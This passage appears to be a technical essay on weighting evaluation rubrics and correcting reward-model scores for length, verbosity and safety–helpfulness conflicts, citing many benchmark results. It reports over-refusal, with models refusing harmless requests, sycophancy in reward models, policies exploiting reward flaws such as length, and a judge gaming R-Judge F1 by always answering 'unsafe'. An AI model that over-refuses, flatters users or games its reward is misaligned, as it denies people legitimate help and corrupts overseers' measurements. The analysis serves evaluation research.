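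They compared three ways to weight the same kind of rubric. JudgeBench has difficult pairs of answers on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and they used 350 of them. PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 10,200 pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena. These are the percentages of pairs on which each judge agreed with the label:

| Benchmark and judge | Equal weights | Weights chosen by an LLM | Whitened weights |
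|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| PPE, GPT-4o | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| PPE, Llama 3.1 405B | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the gap between whitened and LLM-chosen weights is 0.9 points, or about three pairs, which is too small to mean much by itself. But the order is the same in every row, and PPE is a much larger test. The rubrics mattered more than the weights. GPT-4o scored 55.6% on JudgeBench without a rubric. Adding a rubric with equal weights raised the score by 14.4 points, and whitening raised it by another 3.3.

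The rubric writer stops proposing items once a set number have turned out to be redundant or misaligned. When Shen and colleagues raised that number from 15 to 20, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy with whitened weights stayed almost the same, at 73.1%. This fits the double-counting explanation well, because a longer search probably adds more items that repeat each other, and whitening limits their combined influence.

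Whitened weights also did best when rubric scores served as the training reward. On BiGGen Bench, which covers varied open-ended tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 82.8% when trained with whitened weights and 81.3% with equal weights. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.1% with whitened weights and 68.6% with equal weights.

The rubrics grow to about 20 items per prompt, but the procedure samples only eight responses for each. A covariance matrix for 20 items estimated from eight responses has no inverse, so whitening would require more responses or some form of regularization. Shen and colleagues also define their composite with weights of zero or more, which whitening does not guarantee.

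### Which agreement should the weights remove?

A deeper problem is that Shen and colleagues don't estimate the covariance matrix that the error bound uses. The bound uses the covariance of the errors, which is the agreement between items that remains once the true preference is known. They estimate the matrix from unlabeled rubric scores, which gives the total covariance. This also includes the agreement between two items that are both right.

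If each label is equally common, the two matrices have a simple relation. For any two items j and k,

total covariance = error covariance + μj·μk

The second term is valid signal, because two accurate items must often agree. A method that lowers their weights for agreeing treats their accuracy as redundancy.

An evaluator who knows the edges can use either matrix. Write E for the error covariance and T for the total covariance, so that T = E + μμᵀ. A standard identity for inverting such a sum gives

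T^(−1)·μ = E^(−1)·μ / (1 + μᵀE^(−1)μ)

The denominator is a single number that divides every weight equally, so the valid agreement cancels out and the ranking of responses doesn't change. The label-free weights, T^(−1/2)·1, don't contain μ, so there is no similar cancellation, and they change when the wrong matrix replaces the right one.

Two cases show how much this can matter. In both, the verdicts on helpfulness and honesty have variance 1 and correlate at 0.8, the errors are normally distributed, and harmlessness shares no error with the other two. In the first case, helpfulness and honesty are very accurate (edges of 0.89), harmlessness is barely better than guessing (0.2), and all of the correlation comes from the truth. In the second, all three edges are 0.5, and 0.55 of the 0.8 correlation comes from shared error. Each weight is relative to a weight of 1 on harmlessness.

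| Weights | Valid agreement: weight on A and B | Valid agreement: accuracy | Mostly shared error: weight on A and B | Mostly shared error: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 95.6% | 1.00 | 79.4% |
| Whitened with total covariance | 0.77 | 92.6% | 0.79 | 79.9% |
| Whitened with error covariance | 2.19 | 99.2% | 0.76 | 79.9% |
| Best weights, edges known | 21.5 | 99.8% | 0.58 | 80.2% |

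The label-free weights are almost the same in both cases, although the best weights differ greatly. When the agreement is mostly shared error, whitening gains half a point. When the agreement is valid, whitening loses three points compared with equal weights, while using the error covariance would have gained 3.6. The edges chosen here affect the sizes of these differences but not the direction of the mistake.

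An evaluator with some labeled pairs can avoid the mistake by computing the covariance separately for each label, which removes the part due to the true label. The evaluator can also use these labels to roughly estimate each item's edge.

Whitening nevertheless beat equal weights in the experiments. One explanation is that narrow items written by a language model often repeat each other, so much of their agreement is duplication or shared error. Another is that no item was much more accurate than the rest, so lowering the weight of a few did little harm. Whitening the same rubrics with the error covariance would show how much valid agreement the label-free weights removed.

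### Asking which criteria matter

*Not All Criteria Matter* (October 2026) bases its weights on judgments of importance instead of correlations. A language model receives the prompt and the whole rubric, then picks the more important of two criteria. It does this for every pair, in both orders, because order can affect its answer. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion gets a fixed ratio over the other, such as 2 to 1. Otherwise the two count as tied.

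The final weights are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. This is the same kind of calculation as a first principal component, but the table contains judgments of importance, so correlating with other criteria doesn't increase a criterion's weight. If the model judges harmlessness more important than helpfulness and honesty, and judges those two equally important, a ratio of 2 gives weights of 0.5 for harmlessness and 0.25 for each of the others. When the judgments contradict each other too much, for example by forming a cycle, the model is given its earlier answers and compares every pair again.

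The study also provides an independent test of whitening. It kept the rubrics and the judge's yes-or-no verdicts fixed and changed only the weights, so differences in the rubrics could not affect the result. The figures are percentages of pairs in which the composite preferred the better response:

| Benchmark | Equal | LLM assigns all weights at once | Whitened | Importance comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
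| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Whitening improved on equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.7 points on average, while importance comparisons improved on equal weights by 2.6. Some of the lead importance comparisons have over whitening may come from tuning, because the study selected the ratio and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because in a check on four benchmarks, every ratio of 2 or more that the researchers tried still beat whitening on average.

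Asking a model how important the criteria are does not always improve accuracy. When the model had to compare all the pairs in a single query, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 75.8%, lower than with equal weights. But comparing the pairs in separate queries takes 380 queries per round for a rubric with 20 criteria, and on JudgeBench the method used about 112,000 input tokens per example with GPT-4.1.

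The study also used the weights in the rewards for training three small Qwen models and measured each model five ways. Importance weights beat whitened weights in all 15 comparisons, and whitened weights beat equal weights in 13. The exceptions were both on Arena-Hard with Qwen2.5-7B, where the win rate was 55.5% with whitened weights and 56.2% with equal weights.

Importance comparisons do not necessarily fix double counting. The model may rate two overlapping criteria as equally important, which gives both full weight. If it rates helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as equally important, the result is the plain sum, and the overlapping pair, helpfulness and honesty, still accounts for 78% of the variance. Whitening would reduce that share, but it would do the same if harmlessness were replaced by a trivial formatting criterion, because it does not take importance into account.

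## What happens when length is regressed out of every objective of a reward model?

A reward model scores answers, and developers train another language model to write answers that score higher. If a length correction lowers the scores of good long answers, the second model learns to stop writing them, whereas the same error on a leaderboard would only misrank a system.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that corrects all its scores for verbosity before combining them.

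### How ArmoRM penalizes verbosity

ArmoRM scores an answer in four steps:

1. A version of Llama 3 8B reads the prompt and the answer, and a linear layer on top of it predicts 19 ratings, called objectives. They include correctness, honesty, safety and the readability of code.
2. One of the 19 is verbosity, v. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of it from each rating: r_i' = r_i − λ_i·v.
3. A gating network reads the prompt but not the answer and gives each objective a weight, g_i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
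4. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted ratings.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues set each λ in advance so that the adjusted rating had zero Spearman rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. They added this step because most objectives correlated highly with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel a preference that nearly every objective shares.

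Written out, the reward is

Σ g_i·(r_i − λ_i·v) = Σ g_i·r_i − (Σ g_i·λ_i)·v

The subtractions therefore add up to a single penalty on verbosity of size Σ g_i·λ_i. As with Gram-Schmidt, correcting the scores only changes the weights. Here the weights depend on the prompt, so the penalty does too.

Suppose λ is 0.6 for correctness and 0.1 for safety. On a math problem, the gate might put 0.9 of the weight on correctness and 0.1 on safety, which makes the penalty 0.54 + 0.01 = 0.55. On a question about dangerous chemicals, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty is 0.20. The gate can't set the penalty separately from these weights, so to reduce it for a problem that needs a long solution, the gate would also have to change how much correctness counts.

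The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose a full solution to the math problem scores 0.9 on correctness and 0.8 on verbosity, while an unfinished one scores 0.6 and 0.2. If both are equally safe, correctness contributes 0.81 to the full solution's reward and 0.54 to the unfinished one's. After the penalty, these become 0.37 and 0.43, so the unfinished solution ranks higher.

### The cost of zero correlation

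Wang, Xiong and colleagues treat the whole correlation with verbosity as bias, even for correctness and honesty. But a judge can prefer longer answers because they are more complete, as the tests with padded and shortened answers showed. If true correctness has a Pearson correlation of c with verbosity, then a score uncorrelated with verbosity can have a Pearson correlation of at most √(1 − c²) with true correctness, however the reward model is trained. This ceiling is 0.87 when c is 0.5 and 0.71 when c is 0.7.

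The correction could have the opposite sign for safety. If the safest answers in the reference data are mostly short refusals, safety correlates negatively with verbosity, so λ is negative and the subtraction raises the safety scores of long answers.

Zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback also doesn't guarantee zero correlation on other data. If the correctness rating rises by 0.6 per unit of verbosity on UltraFeedback but by only 0.2 on the trained model's answers, subtracting 0.6 per unit leaves a slope of −0.4 on those answers. The slope can keep changing during training because the model's answers change.

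The final reward may still correlate with verbosity, even on UltraFeedback, because each adjusted objective's correlation with verbosity is zero only across all prompts together. For example, adjusted correctness might rise with verbosity on math problems and fall with it on other prompts, so that the two trends cancel out. If the gate gives correctness weight mainly on math problems, the final reward would then rise with verbosity on those problems.

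ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model rates the better of two answers higher. The ordinary reward model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. ArmoRM gained 11.7 points on difficult chat questions and 10.9 on reasoning, but lost 2.5 on ordinary chat. However, ArmoRM also has 19 objectives and a gating network, which the older model lacks, as well as the verbosity adjustment. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report no version without the adjustment and none with fixed weights, so these scores don't show whether the adjustment helped, hurt or made no difference.

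### Separating length during training

An alternative is to teach the reward model to keep length apart from quality. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give it two outputs that share the same underlying features, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred. An extra term in the training loss pushes them apart:

|correlation of quality output with length| − correlation of length output with length

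This term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality output is uncorrelated with length and the length output is perfectly correlated with it. Developers then discard the length output and train the language model on the quality output alone.

This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. To test the effect on trained models, Chen and colleagues plotted win scores against average answer length for many training runs and compared the best results at each length. ODIN did better than an ordinary reward model under two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, even when the ordinary model had a larger tuning budget. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token also helped, but less. Chen and colleagues point out that a penalty meant to eliminate the correlation would have to change during training as the relation between reward and length shifts. ArmoRM's fixed λs have the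 same problem.

Comparing models at equal length is fairer than comparing raw win rates, but it can't show whether a longer answer would have been worth reading. Chen and colleagues' method and test both assume that length measures how far a model has exploited its reward.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested ODIN on prompts unlike those in its training data. They scored the results with a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for human preferences. The gold score rose modestly when they used ODIN to pick the best of several answers, but fell when they used it to train a model with PPO. They concluded that correcting for length alone doesn't stop a model from exploiting its reward. That is plausible, since a model that can't raise its reward by writing more may exploit another flaw. But the gold model was trained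 on ordinary preference data and may itself reward length, so part of the fall may come from a difference in how the two reward models score length.

### Subtracting the average reward for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a reward model's scores without changing the model. They fit a smooth curve that predicts reward from character count, using a local regression that gives the most weight to answers of similar length. The corrected score is the residual from that curve.

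Unlike the straight-line regressions described earlier, this method can remove a curved relation. It takes only 30 seconds to correct 300,000 scores on one processor.

Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that an answer's expected true quality does not depend on its length. If that is wrong, the curve contains real quality, and subtracting it removes that quality from the reward.

Even so, the correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. RewardBench's labels for the better answer are not adjusted for length, so for those models and answer pairs, the correction removed more error than information about quality. Strongly length-biased models gained more, while the scores of weakly biased ones changed only slightly.

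Huang and colleagues also used corrected rewards to choose training examples for four combinations of language model and reward model, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate improved in all four. This is weaker evidence because that metric also sets the length difference to zero and could miss a loss of useful detail.

### When the correctness score does not measure correctness

Subtracting verbosity from a correctness score is useful only if the score contains enough information about correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tested this with right and wrong answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Within each style, right and wrong answers are about the same length on math and code.

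Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. In testing, its correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety domain, where, for example, one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In math and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Changing λ, the weight on the subtracted verbosity score, can't fix this, because the verbosity score doesn't add information about which answer is right.

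The same benchmark also gives good evidence that style bias is real. These are percentages of pairs in which a reward model scored the right answer higher:

| Reward model | Right answer has the more elaborate style | Same style | Wrong answer has the more elaborate style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

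The Skywork model had the best overall average of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested, but did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was more elaborate. In math, its accuracy on such pairs was 28.4%. A perfect style correction would presumably bring the outer columns closer to the middle one without raising the middle one. The SOLAR model seems to prefer plainer answers, so penalizing elaborate ones would make it worse.

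Zhang and colleagues also found that weak objective scores can make a reward model perform worse. When they used scores to pick the best of several answers, averaging a multi-objective model with an ordinary one gave worse results than the ordinary one alone. One multi-objective model based on Mistral 7B scored 52.0% on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50%. Training it jointly with an ordinary preference objective raised that to 64.4%.

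Zhang and colleagues' 8B model matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 on RewardBench's four main categories, using 20,000 rated examples instead of 585,400. It has a gating network like ArmoRM's, but they describe no verbosity adjustment. A model can apparently reach that score without the adjustment, though the two models differ in too many other ways to show that it was useless.

### Reward models that now penalize long answers

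Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length by curating the training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that this can overcorrect. They tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a rewrite of the correct one that averaged 477. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether it is given the original or the rewrite.

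They also tested a correction inside the reward model. They averaged its internal activations for the long correct answers, subtracted the average for the short correct ones, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed a reward. Both sets of answers are correct, so the direction should contain little information about correctness. A regression on ordinary answers lacks this safeguard. The figures are percentages of problems on which the model preferred the correct answer:

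| Reward model | Short correct answer: before | After | Long correct answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa's 83.7% accuracy came almost entirely from length, and it did no better than guessing once length was removed. All four newer models were instead biased toward shorter answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy dropped by 25 points when the correct answer was long, and removing the length direction recovered most of that. These models more often preferred a wrong answer to a padded correct one, which is an error, whereas preferring a short correct answer to a padded one is reasonable.

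A simple correlation between reward and length would not have revealed this penalty on long answers. On RewardBench 2, a newer and broader benchmark, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rewards had a rank correlation of 0.37 with length. An evaluator who saw only that figure would probably lower the scores of long answers, making the penalty worse. Removing the length direction, which helped on the math problems, raised the correlation to 0.44. The two tests use different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable. But if better answers in RewardBench 2 also tend to be longer, a model's rewards can correlate positively with length even if the model scores long answers too low.

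The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Most of the loss came from DeBERTa (2.2 points) and AllenAI-Llama-8B (1.9 points), while two of the Skywork models lost nothing. Fein and colleagues describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals within a margin of five points. That margin is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

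They used the same technique on expressions of uncertainty. Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Afterward, the drop nearly disappeared. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The technique failed for sycophancy, where a reward model favors answers that agree with the user. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with users' wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions that the model would otherwise have gotten wrong, its agreement with users' correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The model's activations apparently did not separate deferring to a mistaken user from accepting useful information, so the technique reduced both.

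### Correcting across all prompts or within one

Huang and colleagues fit their curve to answers from many prompts, but training and answer selection usually compare answers to the same prompt. Harder math problems tend to have longer solutions and might earn lower rewards. A curve fitted across problems would then show reward falling with length. Subtracting that curve would give longer answers a bonus, even among answers to the same problem, where difficulty doesn't vary.

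Fein and colleagues tested the curve on sets of 64 answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled together. Within single prompts, the correlation did not shrink:

| Measure | Original rewards | Huang and colleagues' curve | Length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
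| Size of the correlation within a problem, grade-school math | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the highest-scoring of 64 answers, grade-school math | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

The curve left four of the five reward models with a negative within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval, and all five with a positive one on the math problems. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the curve.

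Removing the length direction did better, but nearly all of its gain in accuracy came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less because they had little length bias within problems to correct.

ArmoRM's λs also come from pooled data, so its penalty could have the same fault. Fein and colleagues did not test it. A developer could check by generating many answers to each prompt and measuring how ArmoRM's reward varies with verbosity among equally correct answers.

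## When does a correction repair a safety and helpfulness composite, and when does it distort it?

Regressing verbosity out of a reward usually lowers the scores of long answers. But when safety and helpfulness correlate negatively, regressing helpfulness out of safety raises the scores of helpful systems, so a harmful system can get a higher safety score because it is helpful.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness pull apart

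Suppose that helpfulness (A) and harmlessness (C) correlate at −0.4 across a set of systems. The best prediction of a system's harmlessness is then −0.4A, and the residual is C + 0.4A. If the evaluator puts helpfulness first and doesn't rescale, the composite is

A + (C + 0.4A) = 1.4A + C

| System | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Corrected composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.4 |
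| More harmless | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The correction reverses the ranking. The more helpful system is one standard deviation above average in helpfulness, so the regression predicts that its harmlessness will be 0.4 below average, and the correction changes its harmlessness score from −1 to −0.6. Its answers are still just as harmful. Across all the systems, the correction lowers the composite's correlation with harmlessness from 0.55 to 0.32 and raises its correlation with helpfulness from 0.55 to 0.74.

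Placing harmlessness first gives A + 1.4C, and the more harmless system wins with a score of 0.34 against −0.4. With only these two criteria, whitening weights them equally and so ranks the systems the same way as the plain sum.

### How common is the conflict?

The conflict is easiest to measure in refusals. A model that refuses more readily will reject more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal, reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between models' refusal rates on safe and toxic prompts. It concludes that for most models, greater safety comes with more over-refusal.

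*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) found nearly the same relation among 24 models, using newly generated prompts that the models could not have memorized. Claude 3.5 handled 99.3% of the harmful prompts safely but answered only 67.8% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3 handled 55.5% of the harmful prompts safely and answered 100% of the harmless ones.

Other researchers found almost no relation. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in control of a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless rewrites.

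The table gives the correlation between safety on harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones, with signs set so that higher is better on both:

| Source | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *OR-Bench* | Models available in 2024 | −0.89 |
| Deniz and colleagues | 24 | −0.84 |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 21 open-weight | −0.03 |
| Nakao and Takemoto | All 72 | −0.10 |
| Nakao and Takemoto | 7 Claude models | −0.89 |
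| Nakao and Takemoto | 7 Gemini models | −0.82 |

The studies probably disagree partly because they define "safe" differently. *OR-Bench* counts refusals on both sets of prompts, so a general tendency to refuse raises both rates. Al Hasan and Biswas also accept a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe. Several of their models almost never gave a harmful answer, which left little variation for a correlation to detect. Their results for harmful answers depended heavily on which LLM judge they used.

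Another reason, suggested by the robot study, is that some models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which raises both scores. In comparisons across developers, this could hide a trade-off that appears among one developer's models. The correlations are rough, though, because each family has only seven models.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives experimental evidence of a trade-off within one training setup. When the harmless training examples were less similar to the patterns that trigger refusals, fewer attacks succeeded but the model refused more harmless requests. The proposed explanation is that the model learns to refuse more broadly, including harmless requests worded like harmful ones. Closely matched examples cut the success rate of one set of attacks from about 85% to 10% while keeping over-refusal down, so better training can ease the trade-off.

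An evaluator who used the correlations in the table as regression slopes would give helpfulness a weight of 1.89 based on *OR-Bench* and 1.03 based on Al Hasan and Biswas.

### A shared tendency to refuse

Suppose the whole correlation of −0.4 comes from a general tendency to refuse, T. Write

A = √0.6·a − √0.4·T

C = √0.6·c + √0.4·T

where a, c and T are independent and have variance 1. Refusing more lowers helpfulness and raises harmlessness by the same amount, so T cancels out of the plain sum:

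A + C = √0.6·(a + c)

In the corrected composite it doesn't cancel:

1.4A + C = √0.6·(1.4a + c) − 0.4√0.4·T

If two systems have the same a and c, the corrected composite gives a higher score to the one that refuses less. The plain sum gives them equal scores, so the correction introduces a bias toward permissive systems.

The same residual can be useful on its own if an evaluator wants a safety score that gives less credit for refusing everything. Replacing C with C + 0.4A lowers the correlation with T from 0.63 to 0.41 and raises the correlation with c, the part of harmlessness that doesn't come from a general tendency to refuse, from 0.77 to 0.85. So here residualizing improves harmlessness as a separate score but distorts the composite.

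### Predicting an outcome or stating what matters

Some composites predict an outcome, and then the correlations among the criteria should affect the weights. Suppose a company wants to predict customer satisfaction, which correlates at 0.5 with helpfulness and at 0.1 with harmlessness. The best weights depend on how the two criteria correlate with each other:

| Correlation of helpfulness and harmlessness | Best weight on helpfulness | Best weight on harmlessness |
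|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| +0.4 | 0.55 | −0.12 |

When helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at −0.4, harmlessness gets a larger weight than its correlation with satisfaction alone would justify, because the more harmless systems tend to be less helpful, which hides some of what harmlessness contributes. Even the negative weight in the last row is fine if the company only wants to predict satisfaction.

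Other composites state a value judgment, for example that one standard deviation of harmlessness is worth as much as one of helpfulness. The correlation between the two scores can't determine their relative value. If developers released a dozen systems that are both helpful and harmless, the correlation could rise from −0.4 to 0. The corrected composite's weight on helpfulness would then drop from 1.4 to 1, even though the older systems still give the same answers and do the same harm.

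A correlation can still be a sign of double counting, but helpfulness and harmlessness are clearly not two readings of the same quality.

Standardizing has a similar weakness, because a standard deviation depends on which systems are in the sample. A value judgment is more stable when stated in natural units, for example as the number of harmless requests a system may refuse in order to prevent one more harmful answer.

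HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, shows why a composite's purpose matters. Its average includes XSTest, a benchmark that measures over-refusal. Across ten models, Deniz and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of −0.51 between XSTest and safety on fresh harmful prompts. Their criticism of HELM for mixing the two properties is fair if the average is supposed to predict which models will refuse harmful requests. But if the average is supposed to reward models for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, XSTest belongs in it. Without XSTest, a model could do well on most of the remaining tests by refusing everything.

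### Testing a correction before using it

An evaluator should first explain why the scores correlate. *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification* (Wysocki, Lawson and Rhemtulla, 2022) argues that researchers must propose and defend a causal structure when they choose control variables, because controlling for the wrong variable can increase bias. It notes that published studies rarely justify the choice explicitly. The paper is about estimating causal effects in psychology, but an evaluator who residualizes a score relies on the same kind of assumption.

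A negative correlation may come from selection rather than a shared tendency to refuse. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are normally distributed and unrelated across all the models that developers train, and developers release only the half with the highest sums. Among the released models, the two will correlate at about −0.47, because a model that is weak on one has to be strong on the other. Release is then a collider, a variable that both traits affect. An evaluator who residualized harmlessness on helpfulness would be correcting for the developers' release decisions.

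A correction should also improve agreement with an outcome that doesn't share the suspected bias. This makes a human-preference leaderboard a weak test of a length correction, because voters also favor length. Suppose quality (Q) and length (L) are independent and have variance 1, the judge's score is Q + L, and the voters' score is Q + 0.6L:

| Score | Correlation with voters | Correlation with quality |
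|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, Q + L | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Partly corrected, Q + 0.6L | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Fully corrected, Q | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The perfect correction agrees with the voters less than the uncorrected score does. Agreement is highest when the correction reproduces the voters' bias, as AlpacaEval's may have done.

Questions with verifiable answers are a better test of a length correction. For safety, fresh harmful prompts rule out benchmark memorization as an explanation for a high score, but they still reward a general tendency to refuse. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful prompts in *SSP-Bench*, so the evaluator needs harmless prompts too.

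The evaluator can easily check whether a correction is stable by rerunning it with a different order, different reference data, or one developer's models left out at a time. In Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was near zero, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when they left out each developer in turn. Deniz and colleagues found that the average safety score from aiXamine, an existing leaderboard, had a rank correlation with safety on fresh prompts of 0.47 across ten models but −0.02 across their full set.

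To test for gaming, an evaluator can score systems that deserve to do badly. R-Judge asks models to spot unsafe agent actions. Its headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records caught). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 real models scored lower than this.

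Regressing out capability would probably make this worse. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores, so the regression would predict a low F1 for a weak model. A weak model that always answered "unsafe" would then get a large positive residual. Balanced accuracy gives a model that always answers the same way a score of 0.5, as it should, without any regression.

Two obvious test cases for a composite of helpfulness and harmlessness are a system that refuses every request and one that answers every request. If the composite averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, both systems score 50%. With a weight of 1.4 on compliance and 1 on refusal, the system that answers everything scores 58% and the one that refuses everything scores 42%.

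### What the alternatives cost

Rewriting overlapping criteria can reduce the problem before any scoring. Shen and colleagues had a language model split any rubric item that more than two of eight sample responses satisfied, then filter out redundant or misdirected items. These are the percentages of pairs on which GPT-4o agreed with the label:

| Rubric | JudgeBench | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
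| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |

Carelessly made rubrics gave worse results than no rubrics. Splitting and filtering added 3.2 points on JudgeBench and 6.5 on the votes. Whitening afterward added about as much on JudgeBench, but less than half as much on the votes.

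The filter requires extra model calls and another assumption, that the stronger model's answers are better. It drops any item on which answers from Llama 3 8B rank above answers from GPT-4o, so it could drop a valid safety item on which the weaker model is more careful.

Merging criteria is simpler. An evaluator can average helpfulness and honesty and then add harmlessness, but the merged score no longer shows when an answer is helpful but dishonest. Merging can also hide a conflict between tests. aiXamine averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful prompts with two that scan its output for harmful text. The refusal tests alone had a rank correlation of 0.67 with safety on fresh prompts, compared with −0.02 for all nine tests.

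Deniz and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of test separately. They say models that refuse often score low on the output scans because they write little text to flag. But having less to flag should raise a safety score, so those two tests may be faulty.

Length-matched comparisons avoid estimating the effect of length, and they exposed some of the over-correction in AlpacaEval. However, they require more baseline answers. Using five length bands for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions takes 4,025 baseline answers instead of 805. Length matching is also a poor fit for safety, because a good refusal may be one sentence long while the harmful answer it replaces is two pages long.

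With a minimum safety score, no amount of helpfulness makes up for too much harm. If the minimum harmlessness is −0.5, the system that scored 1 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness fails, whatever the correlations are. The evaluator can then rank the remaining systems by helpfulness. This ranking gives no credit for being safer than the minimum, and whether a system near the minimum passes depends partly on chance. With 200 test prompts and a minimum of 90% safe responses, a system whose true rate is 92% fails about one time in eight, and one whose true rate is 88% passes about one time in five.

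A minimum safety score also works only as well as the test it is based on. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on aiXamine's safety tests and Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.6%, so a 90% minimum would admit Llama and reject Qwen. But on fresh harmful prompts, Llama scored 51.7% and Qwen scored 99.1%.

Averages can hide failures too. In tests of whether models reveal private information, GPT-5 never leaked it in response to structured database requests but did so in 93.4% of requests to paraphrase a document. An evaluator who cares about both kinds of request would need to set a minimum score for each.

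Reporting raw and corrected scores side by side, as Arena does for some of its leaderboards, shows how much the correction matters. However, developers can advertise whichever score suits them, and a training reward still has to be a single number. Reporting the criteria separately can sometimes settle a comparison without any weights, as in these results from Al Hasan and Biswas on *OR-Bench* prompts:

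| Model | Refuses benign prompts | Gives unsafe answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

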